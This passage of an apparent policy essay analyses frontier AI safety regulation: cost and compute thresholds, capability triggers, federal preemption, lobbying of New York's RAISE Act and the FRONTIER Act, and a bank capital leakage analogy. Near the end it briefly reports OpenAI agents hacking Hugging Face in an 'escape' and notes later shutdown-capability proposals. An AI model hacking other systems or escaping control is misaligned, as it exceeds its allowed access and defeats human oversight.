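Thresholds based on cost become outdated in a similar way. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure covers only one run, so it understates what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. But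 the bill's threshold was based on training cost, and changing it would have taken another bill.

A training-compute threshold also doesn't account for improvements made after training. A developer can let a trained model work longer on each question, which may improve its answers without adding to the compute used in training.

The EU's threshold is somewhat flexible because it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. The AI Office has wide discretion over which models qualify, according to Winter and Bullock, but it cannot change the Act's focus on models rather than companies. That focus has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

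### Too early or too late

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that by the time a technology's effects are clear, the technology has become hard to change. Regulators who act early may miss the real danger, but if they wait, companies will have invested in ways of working that don't fit the new rule, customers will depend on their products, and anyone may have downloaded the model weights.

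The EU's 2021 proposal for regulating AI did not account for general-purpose models. Winter and Bullock give an American example of a law overtaken by technology, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping just before the personal computer made most of the law irrelevant. They think the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better. The internet example is weak support for waiting to regulate frontier AI, because a government could correct most early mistakes about websites later, but it could not undo a lethal pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI.

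Amodei used the dilemma to explain why Anthropic first asked only for transparency laws. In June 2026, when he called for binding tests, he worried that policymakers' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. If he is right about that, and right that stricter laws in 2023 and 2024 would have been premature, lawmakers should have acted around the first half of 2025, before Anthropic had asked for binding tests. The period in which a law would be neither premature nor late may therefore be shorter than the time it takes to pass one.

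### Letting an agency update the rules

A legislature can set the goal and let an agency update the details. An agency can usually revise a definition much sooner than Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Early versions of SB 1047 would have let a regulator update the definition of a covered model. Winter and Bullock think the legislature probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure startups that the bill would not reach them. Letting a regulator change the definition would have left startups less certain of that.

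Giving an agency discretion to adapt the rules makes them less accountable to voters. In its markup of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that an "adaptive" agency is one with discretion, and that the companies with the most technical knowledge can lobby it continuously. American administrative law limits this danger by requiring agencies to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule. Skipping the consultation would be faster, but it would remove one of the main protections against capture. The Supreme Court has also recently limited how much power Congress can delegate.

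Delegation does not guarantee speed, as the European standards show. In October 2025, the standards bodies tried to catch up by having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the public can still comment on each draft, but if the response is favourable, the bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the loss of accountability is already a concern.

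The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was ready much sooner than formal standards. However, the European Parliament notes that the code gives developers less legal certainty, because only formal standards carry a presumption of compliance.

### Triggers and expiry dates

Under a capability trigger, a duty begins only when a model shows a specified ability. For instance, a law might require military-grade security once a model can plan a cyberattack without help. The duty costs companies nothing before then, and cheaper computing does not make the trigger outdated.

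A trigger needs a safety margin, because a model can improve between tests. If inspectors test every six months and task length doubles every four months, models may be able to do tasks 2.8 times as long by the next test. A regulator that wants to act before models can do 100-hour tasks would have to set the trigger at about 35 hours. If task length doubles every seven months instead, a trigger of about 55 hours would be enough.

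Under this arrangement, developers cannot know when an expensive duty will begin. The trigger is also only as reliable as the tests it depends on, and there is still no accepted test for loss of control.

An expiry date requires legislators to reconsider a rule after a set time. This is useful when they expect to know much more in a few years, and it makes an early rule less risky. But with a four-month doubling time, nine doublings would still occur between votes on a law that expires after three years. Companies may also put off expensive safety work if they expect the law to lapse.

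The deadline's effect depends largely on what happens if it passes without a decision. If a safety rule then expires, legislators who want it gone only have to block its renewal. The rule could instead stay in force until they replace it, although an outdated rule might then remain for years. A legislature could also let only the numerical thresholds expire and keep the duty to test. The same question of what happens after a missed deadline applies to the government evaluator in OpenAI's plan. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests either funding the evaluator to keep up with the number of models or giving it a limited extension.

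### Preparing before imposing duties

In a regulatory market, authorised private evaluators could update their tests without waiting for a new law. But the public would give up some direct control, and developers may have to satisfy changing requirements from different evaluators. A government office would still have to license and supervise the evaluators.

Much of the lag comes from building the institutions needed to carry out the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that OpenAI's plan presents several years of work as a list of duties. The audits require qualified auditors, who need common standards, and those standards depend on measurements that do not yet exist. A law can set a deadline for an audit, but it will have little effect if nobody can perform one.

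Winter and Bullock would therefore build the government's capacity to regulate before imposing heavy duties. They want reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protection, government tests, better security at the companies and much more hiring. They also suggest a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They describe the burden of an abandoned federal reporting rule as about five companies each sending one email every few months.

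If an agency needs two years to recruit staff and set up secure testing, and starts only after a dangerous ability appears, there would be six more doublings at the four-month rate, a 64-fold increase, before it was ready. Money alone would not remove this delay. A House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, but the Institute for Security and Technology expects the main constraints to be shortages of experts and classified computing facilities. Many of the best candidates would come from the companies the agency examines, so it would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

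Preparation leaves the public exposed in the meantime. Winter and Bullock accept this partly because they think AI will probably do more good than harm, as new technologies usually have. They concede that preparation may not be enough if serious dangers are close. Even with better staff and information, an agency could not stop a model unless a legislature had already given it that power.

Emergency powers would provide the fastest response, but Winter and Bullock do not recommend radically expanding them. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. The same powers might be useful in a real emergency. A narrower version could limit orders to listed dangers, make them expire after a few weeks and let a court review them. These limits would slow some responses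 but make the powers harder to use against a political opponent.

### How quickly a single project could respond

The managers of a single project could change its tests or stop a training run the day they learned of a problem, but they would still have to notice the problem.

Suppose noticing takes three months in every case, and task length doubles every four months.

| Who responds | Further time needed | Growth in task length before the response |
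|---|---|---|
| Project managers | Almost none | 1.7 times |
| Regulator that already has the power to stop a model | 2 months | 2.4 times |
| Legislature that has to pass a new law | 36 months | About 860 times |

In this example, most of the project's advantage over a floor disappears if the regulator already has the power, staff and access it needs. The suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act would give it that kind of power. A regulator would still be slower than the project's managers, and it would need enough access to notice problems in models that developers use only internally.

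A single project also has no advantage until it exists. A publicly accountable merger would need a law, and an international project would need an agreement between governments. If either took three years, developers would keep racing in the meantime, just as they would while waiting for a binding safety floor.

Managers who can act at once may choose not to, for instance because they fear a foreign rival. They can also weaken safeguards as quickly as they can strengthen them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A developer bound by a floor cannot go below it without first persuading a legislature or agency to change the rule. The slowness that delays a floor's response to new dangers can therefore also protect it from a sudden loss of caution.

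## Whether national rules survive lobbying and preemption

Legislatures are slow to change laws, but this protects a safety floor only as long as the companies that oppose it fail to get it changed. Developers have to guess in advance whether the floor will last, because much safety work is worthwhile for a developer only if the law still binds its rivals when the work is finished.

Suppose a developer has to design next year's model before it knows whether the floor will still be in force. With the payoffs of the earlier two-developer game, a careful design brings 35 if the law survives. If Congress repeals the law, the rival goes Fast, and the careful design brings −8 while a fast one would have brought 20. Suppose also that a developer with a fast design has to redo the work if the law survives, and ends up with 10. If *q* is the probability that the law survives, the careful design is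 the better choice when

35*q* − 8(1 − *q*) > 10*q* + 20(1 − *q*),

which means *q* > 28/53, or about 53%.

A law with a 20% chance of repeal each year has an 80% chance of surviving for one year, but only a 51% chance of surviving for three. With these payoffs, the developer would start a one-year safety project and skip a three-year one. Expected repeal therefore most discourages slow safety work, such as redesigning a model so that people can still read its reasoning. The cost of complying late matters too. If the developer could fix a fast design cheaply and still get a payoff of 30, the law's chance of survival would have to exceed 85% for early caution to be the better choice.

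Doubts about whether a law will last may also contribute to its repeal, because they may lead companies to put off compliance. Those companies have more to gain from repeal than companies that have already paid to comply, so they have more reason to lobby for it.

### Federal minimums and federal maximums

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A federal law can set a minimum and let states require more, or it can forbid stricter state rules, which makes the minimum a maximum as well. A moratorium stops states from regulating but sets no federal standard.

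| Federal law | Weaker state law | Stricter state law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum only | Gives way | Stands |
| Minimum and maximum | Gives way | Gives way |
| Moratorium | Blocked, with no federal standard | Blocked, with no federal standard |

Whether a federal law replaces state laws or adds to them affects how many legislatures an opponent has to persuade. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each have a 30% chance of repealing their frontier AI laws within three years. If those chances are independent, there is a 2.7% chance that all three laws are repealed. If a single federal law with the same 30% chance of repeal replaces them, the chance of ending up with no floor is 30%. The real chances are not independent, since the same companies lobby everywhere, and a federal law may be harder to repeal than a state one. But a federal minimum that leaves the state laws in force keeps them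 as a backup.

### From the SB 1047 veto to the House draft

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The following summer, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. California then enacted the milder SB 53. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a new attempt that November. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), an effort to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

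President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the main legal objection, made by Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. By late November 2026, it was still unclear whether the task force would obtain a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

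Federal pressure has nevertheless had some effect. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024. In May 2026, facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, it replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. In Utah, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back.

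Other states went ahead with their own AI bills. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act eight days after Trump's order. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released their House draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. Broadband Breakfast reported that the draft's transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A developer planning a four-year safety project could not have counted on either the federal floor or the state laws it displaced.

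### Two texts before and after lobbying

New York's RAISE Act lost its toughest parts between passage and signature. The legislature passed it in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
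|---|---|---|
| Large developers are those with | More than $100 million in computing costs | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Developers may not deploy them | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office that receives reports |

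The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the ban on deployment was dropped in the governor's negotiations. This was probably the largest loss, because the ban would have given the state grounds to object to a particular release. The lower fines also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a company with a turnover of $500 million gained $12.5 million by skipping three months of tests. A $30 million fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were above 42%, but a $3 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

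Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to technology industry pressure on sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails. Some of the changes also had a better justification, consistency with California law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the revenue threshold is now identical to California's, which may make it easier for a developer to comply in both states.

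A lopsided vote for a safety law is poor evidence that legislators will defend its details. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against New York's RAISE Act before the vote, according to *RTFB*, a commentary that supports the bill, but the bill passed easily. The law was weakened after that vote. A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders and the sponsor after a bill has passed, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. The Senate then approved the weaker version by 58 to 1, the same margin as the original, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

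The House draft moved mostly in the other direction. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, took over the draft's frontier provisions. Trahan released an outline of a further revision on 19 November.

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Laws specifically on developing AI models | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the bill |
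| Duration | Three years | No expiry in the official summary | Full text not released |
| Audits | Every six months | Yearly, plus continuous assessment of the very large developers | Adds audits of AI systems that help to build new models |

The July bill would have displaced fewer state laws, but perhaps for longer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the existing state floors for frontier developers. The November outline would leave those laws in force wherever they are stricter.

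Lobbying by other people also explains some of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the June draft turned a state floor into a "federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state that week. Unions also objected, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

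### The Senate talks and the November elections

A separate Senate bill would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act by requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would also have overridden state laws on some of the same risks.

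On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Trump then suggested he would not sign new rules. By early December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

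The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even united Democrats would need four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

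The same vote requirements would protect a federal floor once it existed, because its opponents would need the House, 60 senators and a willing president to repeal it. But they could weaken it more easily by cutting the regulator's budget, or by electing a president who does not enforce it. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the June draft authorised money for CAISI only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. After that, a minority opposed to the floor could weaken it by blocking renewal.

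A law that both parties support is less vulnerable to these tactics. In June, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). But Obernolte had not signed on to the November changes, and Trahan may advance the bill without him. As written, her version would be a better floor, but it might not survive a Republican majority, and developers would plan for that possibility.

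### What the political money achieved

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table's figures come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit republished as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's total is the group's own figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
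|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates; Anthropic in part |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores' primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

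*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal election records that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the New York contest in which Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, lost. Bloomberg's figure for that contest is slightly higher, at $23 million.

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Only 5% of the direct spending that Sledge tracked went to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. In Florida,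 the group spent over $2 million on a candidate for governor who won and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Spending alone does not explain Bores's defeat, since his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. His loss might still make other legislators nervous, but two architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

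Voters were worried about AI, but often about problems that a frontier safety floor doesn't address. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) stresses opposition to data centres. A legislator could satisfy many of these voters by restricting construction without requiring a safety audit. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group may be more effective between elections, when fewer voters are watching and it needs only to delay or weaken a bill.

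### The case against fifty sets of rules

The industry's complaint about state laws is partly right. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, points out that states can define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require age checks while limiting the personal data a company may use for them. A company cannot resolve that kind of conflict by following the stricter rule. Schruers adds that the costs are heaviest for small businesses, some of which may withdraw from the strictest states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

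There is also a safety argument for a national rule. Preparing similar reports for several states could take scarce evaluators away from more useful work, and state agencies would struggle to hire evaluators. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

The complaint is weaker for frontier developers than for the whole industry. Most of those 1,134 bills would not have set rules for training frontier models, and New York amended its law partly to match California's. Small businesses fall below the revenue thresholds. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

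A company can support a strong federal floor and still want a single rulebook and one regulator. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, obtained by Politico, would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. It would also require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge before suspending a model.

A federal minimum would not make the rules completely uniform for companies, and it could be difficult to judge which state laws it displaces. If a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but fines violators $1 million, while the federal law allows 15 days and fines them $10 million, it is not obvious which law is more protective. Congress could reduce such disputes by comparing individual duties instead of whole laws, and by letting developers file one report that every regulator accepts. That would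 remove much of the duplicated work while still letting states require more. Fiefia said of a proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and states could respond to new dangers sooner than Congress.

### Whether floors erode or recover

New York's smaller fines, Colorado's replacement law and the bill that died in Utah are reasons to expect floors to erode, but they could also recover. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a series of proposals from both parties after OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. One would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down.

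None of these proposals has become law, so the evidence for recovery is weaker than it looks. The incident also explains little of the FRONTIER Act. A co-sponsor cited the escape in a statement from Lori Trahan's office, but the sponsors had already spent most of seven weeks revising the June draft. The later move to protect stricter state laws came after an election in which data centres mattered at least as much as rogue agents.

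Most of the evidence for erosion concerns rules that had not yet taken effect. New York weakened RAISE before it bound anyone, and the Utah bill never passed. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time to weaken it. The American record therefore shows that lobbying can remove bans and large fines while a law is being written, but it does not yet show how long a frontier floor lasts once developers have built their work around it.

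In the three states with frontier AI laws, duties to publish safety plans and report incidents have so far survived every round of lobbying and attempted preemption. These duties burden developers least, so their survival is weak evidence that a licensing requirement or a long compulsory delay would survive too.

Strengthening safety rules after incidents would help most if the early incidents were small and legislators acted on them quickly. A floor that strengthens only after a disaster does not protect against the first one. Developers would also have more reason to plan for the current weak rule than for a stronger one that might follow an accident, unless a later law punished them for earlier conduct.

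### Budgets and elections in a single project

A merged project would partly solve the problem of companies expecting safety rules to be repealed. Companies that had handed over their staff, models and data centres could not return to racing right after an election, whereas a company bound by a safety floor can keep a faster development plan ready and use it as soon as the law lapses.

A national project would depend on elections more directly than a safety floor would. A new president could replace its leaders or order them to hurry without persuading Congress to change a safety standard. Even a board with authority from Congress could resist only until its members came up for reappointment.

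A single project would also need far more money. Belfield estimates that within a decade one training run could cost 100 to 1,000 times the annual funding the June draft would have given CAISI. Legislators would have to keep approving sums like that through recessions and changes of government. If they stopped, the staff might return to private companies with everything they had learned, and the race could resume with more capable models than before the merger. A project could avoid relying on annual budgets by selling access to its models, as MacAskill's would, but legislators would then lose one of their main ways to control it.

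## What bank capital rules show about floors and leakage

American safety floors for AI are too new to show how companies behave after years under them. Banks have had a common international minimum capital requirement since 1988, and economists have measured how much lending moved to lenders the rules don't cover.

### Why a safer bank can lose business

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes, mostly deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. If a bank has lent $100 using $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, it can lose $8 before its depositors are at risk. With $4 of capital, it could lose only $4. The bank lends out its capital along with the deposits rather than keeping it as cash in a vault.

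Shareholders lose their money first, so they expect a higher return than depositors. Suppose shareholders want 12% a year and depositors accept 3%. A bank with 8% capital then pays 3.72% to fund a loan (0.08 × 12% + 0.92 × 3%), and a bank with 4% capital pays 3.36%. On a $1 million loan, the bank with less capital saves $3,600 a year, and it can pass on some of that saving to win customers from its safer rival. The safer bank's extra funding cost is equivalent to the alignment tax, and losing customers is its penalty for caution.

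Economists disagree about how large this penalty is. Shareholders in a safer bank take less risk, so they should accept a lower return. If they accepted 10% from the bank with 8% capital, its disadvantage would shrink from 0.36 to 0.20 percentage points. Taxpayers fund part of the remaining difference. Banks can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits, and because governments insure deposits, depositors have little reason to demand higher interest from a weak bank. A bank with little capital therefore saves money partly by leaving the public with some of its risk, and a racing AI developer leaves the public with risk in much the same way.

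### Two accounts of the 1988 Accord

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, agreed on the first Basel Accord in 1988. The accord required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Risk weighting means that safer assets count for less than their full value. A $100 loan to an ordinary company counted in full and required $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage usually counted as $50 and required $4, and a bond issued by a rich country's government required no capital.

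The Accord's two stated aims were to make the banking system sounder and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks" (quoted by the Cato Institute). The second aim referred largely to Japanese banks, which could fund themselves more cheaply than their competitors and captured over a third of international lending in the 1980s.

On one account of the Accord's origin, every country stood to gain. Each government wanted safer banks, but none wanted to raise its requirements alone because its banks would lose business abroad. A common minimum solved this problem, just as a floor solves the two-developer game.

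Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that domestic politics explains the Accord better. On their account, politicians sometimes propose international institutions to escape a dilemma at home, and deliberately design them to shift wealth from one country to another. American politicians faced such a dilemma in the 1980s, when voters angry about the banks' losses on loans to Latin America wanted stricter rules, and the banks complained that these would help their foreign competitors. An international standard let the politicians satisfy the voters and pass some of the cost to Japan.

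According to Oatley and Nabors, the other countries agreed only after the United States used its power in financial markets to prevent them from keeping the existing arrangements. American and British regulators had announced a joint standard in 1987, so foreign banks might have had to meet it to do business in New York and London.

In the earlier example of unequal compliance costs, Developer B got 20 from racing but only 15 under the floor, so it would have refused to join. Under such pressure, refusing would cut B off from A's customers and leave it with 12, so B would join even though it preferred the original race.

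The need for pressure is evidence against the idea that everyone gained, but not conclusive evidence, because a country that expects to gain may still hold out for better terms. Both accounts can also be true, since more capital makes a Japanese bank safer whatever the Americans' motive for demanding it. The Cato Institute doubts that common capital rules achieved either of the Accord's aims, or that equalising competition in this way was desirable.

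### A $100 loan on and off the books

Banks soon found ways to keep the profit from a loan while holding much less capital against it. One was the conduit, a separate company that a bank set up to buy loans and other assets. The conduit paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is debt due within days or months. It normally repaid investors by selling new paper, and the bank promised it a short-term credit line in case new investors did not appear.

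Regulators treated this promise as protection against a temporary cash shortage and assumed that the investors bore the risk of bad loans. American rules therefore cut the capital requirement on such guarantees by at least 90% until 2010. The table compares the two ways of holding a $100 loan to a company, using the same 12% and 3% returns and assuming that investors in commercial paper also accept 3%.

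| | On the bank's books | In a conduit with a credit line |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $8.00 | $0.80 at most |
| Yearly cost of funding the loan | $3.72 | $3.07 |
| Capital left if the bank bears a $5 loss | $3.00 | None, with $4.20 of the loss uncovered |

The last row shows why moving the loan did not make the bank safer. When investors worried about the conduit's assets, they could refuse to buy new paper, and the bank had to provide the cash. Because the paper fell due quickly, most investors could be repaid before the loans officially defaulted. The bank bore the loss and had to cover $4.20 of it from capital it held against other loans.

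*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that commercial banks had used conduits to securitise assets worth $1.3 trillion. The banks would have needed $104 billion of capital to hold all of those assets on their books at the full risk weight. With a 90% reduction on all of them, they would have needed $10.4 billion. The real saving was smaller, because some assets had lower risk weights and some guarantees did not qualify for the reduction.

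Banks with less capital designed their guarantees to save more of it, so the floor leaked most at the banks with the least protection against losses. The published version of *Securitization Without Risk Transfer* calls avoiding capital rules an important motive for setting up conduits, while the working-paper version called it the main one. When investors stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper at the start of the financial crisis of 2007–09, most of the losses stayed with the banks.

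A similar dispute continues over unused credit lines that banks can cancel at any time, such as the unspent part of a credit card limit. Banks now hold no capital against these lines. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that American regulators want banks to hold capital against 10% of them, which would come to $0.80 for an unused $100 line with the full risk weight. Banks warn that they may have to offer less credit. Regulators answer that banks might not cancel the lines in a crisis.

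### How much lending moved to others

Conduits kept the risk with the banks that the floor covered. Lending can also move to shadow banks, companies that lend without taking deposits and face lighter rules than banks, or to banks supervised by another country's regulator.

The clearest estimate of leakage comes from Britain, where regulators have set a separate capital minimum for each bank since the first Basel Accord and changed these minimums over time. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012), in *Does Macro-Pru Leak?*, used the changes to measure how lending responded. The minimums applied to British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' British branches, which are legally part of the parent and follow its home country's capital rules.

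Regulated banks lent less when their capital requirements rose. When requirements rose for a comparable group of regulated banks, foreign branches lent more, which offset about a third of the cut in lending. A £90 million cut by regulated banks would therefore reduce total lending by about £60 million. The estimate may understate the leakage, since companies can also sell bonds or borrow from lenders that are not banks.

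If a regulator is trying to restrain a lending boom, a leak of one-third means losing a third of the restraint. The leak matters less if the goal is to make British banks safer, because the regulated banks still hold the extra capital. Similarly, an AI speed rule is weakened when work moves to an uncovered developer, while a safety-effort rule still makes the covered developers more careful. But the uncovered developer may then cause a disaster that affects everyone. Foreign bank branches raise the same worry on a smaller scale.

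American evidence shows which loans are most likely to move. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) studied large corporate loans shared by several lenders. A confidential register kept by bank supervisors let them compare lenders that held parts of the same loan at the same time, so differences in loan quality could not explain the results. They also looked at unexpected features of the American version of Basel III, the stricter rules that followed the financial crisis. These features tightened requirements for some banks more than others.

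Irani and colleagues found that banks with less capital kept less of the loans, especially when a loan had a high capital requirement or capital was scarce, and nonbanks took their place. They also found that this could make credit less stable. In the 2008 crisis, borrowers were less likely to be able to renew a loan from a nonbank whose own funding could disappear quickly. That crisis came before the Basel III rules, so it shows the danger of relying on fragile nonbanks rather than the effect of those rules.

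The shift was larger in home loans. Shadow banks' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018). The researchers compared places where banks were more or less exposed to four new burdens: capital requirements, the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over past lending, and a move to a stricter supervisor after one agency closed. Banks shrank more where the burdens were heavier, and shadow banks replaced some of the lost lending.

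Using a model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. The 60% covers all the regulatory burdens, including the lawsuits, so it is not a leakage rate for capital requirements. It also measures what caused shadow banks to grow, whereas the British figure measures how much of a rule's effect others undid, and regulation could account for 60% of the growth whether that leak was small or large.

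*Bank Balance Sheet Capacity and the Limits of Shadow Banks* (2018), by the same economists, shows a limit to this movement. Shadow banks, which by then made more than half of new American mortgages, replace banks mainly in loans that are easy to package and sell to investors. A lender that has to keep a loan needs stable long-term funding, and deposits give banks a large advantage in getting it. Leakage therefore depends on both how strict the rule is and whether firms outside the rule can get what the activity requires.

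### The size of nonbank finance today

Nonbanks held 51.0% of the world's financial assets at the end of 2024, according to the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators. Their assets grew 9.4% that year to $256.8 trillion, while banks' assets grew 4.7%.

These figures exaggerate how much activity has moved beyond the reach of bank regulation. The total includes pension funds, insurers and investment funds, most of which do not do what banks do. Rising share prices accounted for over 85% of the growth in equity funds. The nonbank share is also close to its pre-pandemic level, so it does not show a steady shift away from banks.

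The FSB also publishes a narrower total of $76.3 trillion, 15.4% of global financial assets, for activities that may carry bank-like risks, such as sudden withdrawals by investors. This total grew by 12.7% in 2024. Funds that investors might rush to leave make up about three-quarters of it. Lenders that depend on short-term funding hold $6.1 trillion, and securitisation vehicles hold $5.3 trillion. Even this total may overstate the risks, since the FSB does not account for steps taken to reduce them.

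Regulators know less about lending once it leaves the banks. In private credit, funds and other nonbanks lend directly to companies. The FSB could not consistently identify these lenders because the participating countries had no standard definition of private credit in their official reports. Banks also remain exposed to nonbanks, which borrow from them and hold deposits with them. A regulator may therefore be unable to track a risk that can still harm the banks it supervises.

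AI regulators could face the same loss of information. A developer that moves its research outside a floor would no longer have to file risk reports or admit auditors, so the government would know least about the developers it had least power to restrain. Regulators could require reports from more developers than have to run the costly tests, which would let them measure leakage before deciding whether to extend the tests.

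### American capital rules in 2026

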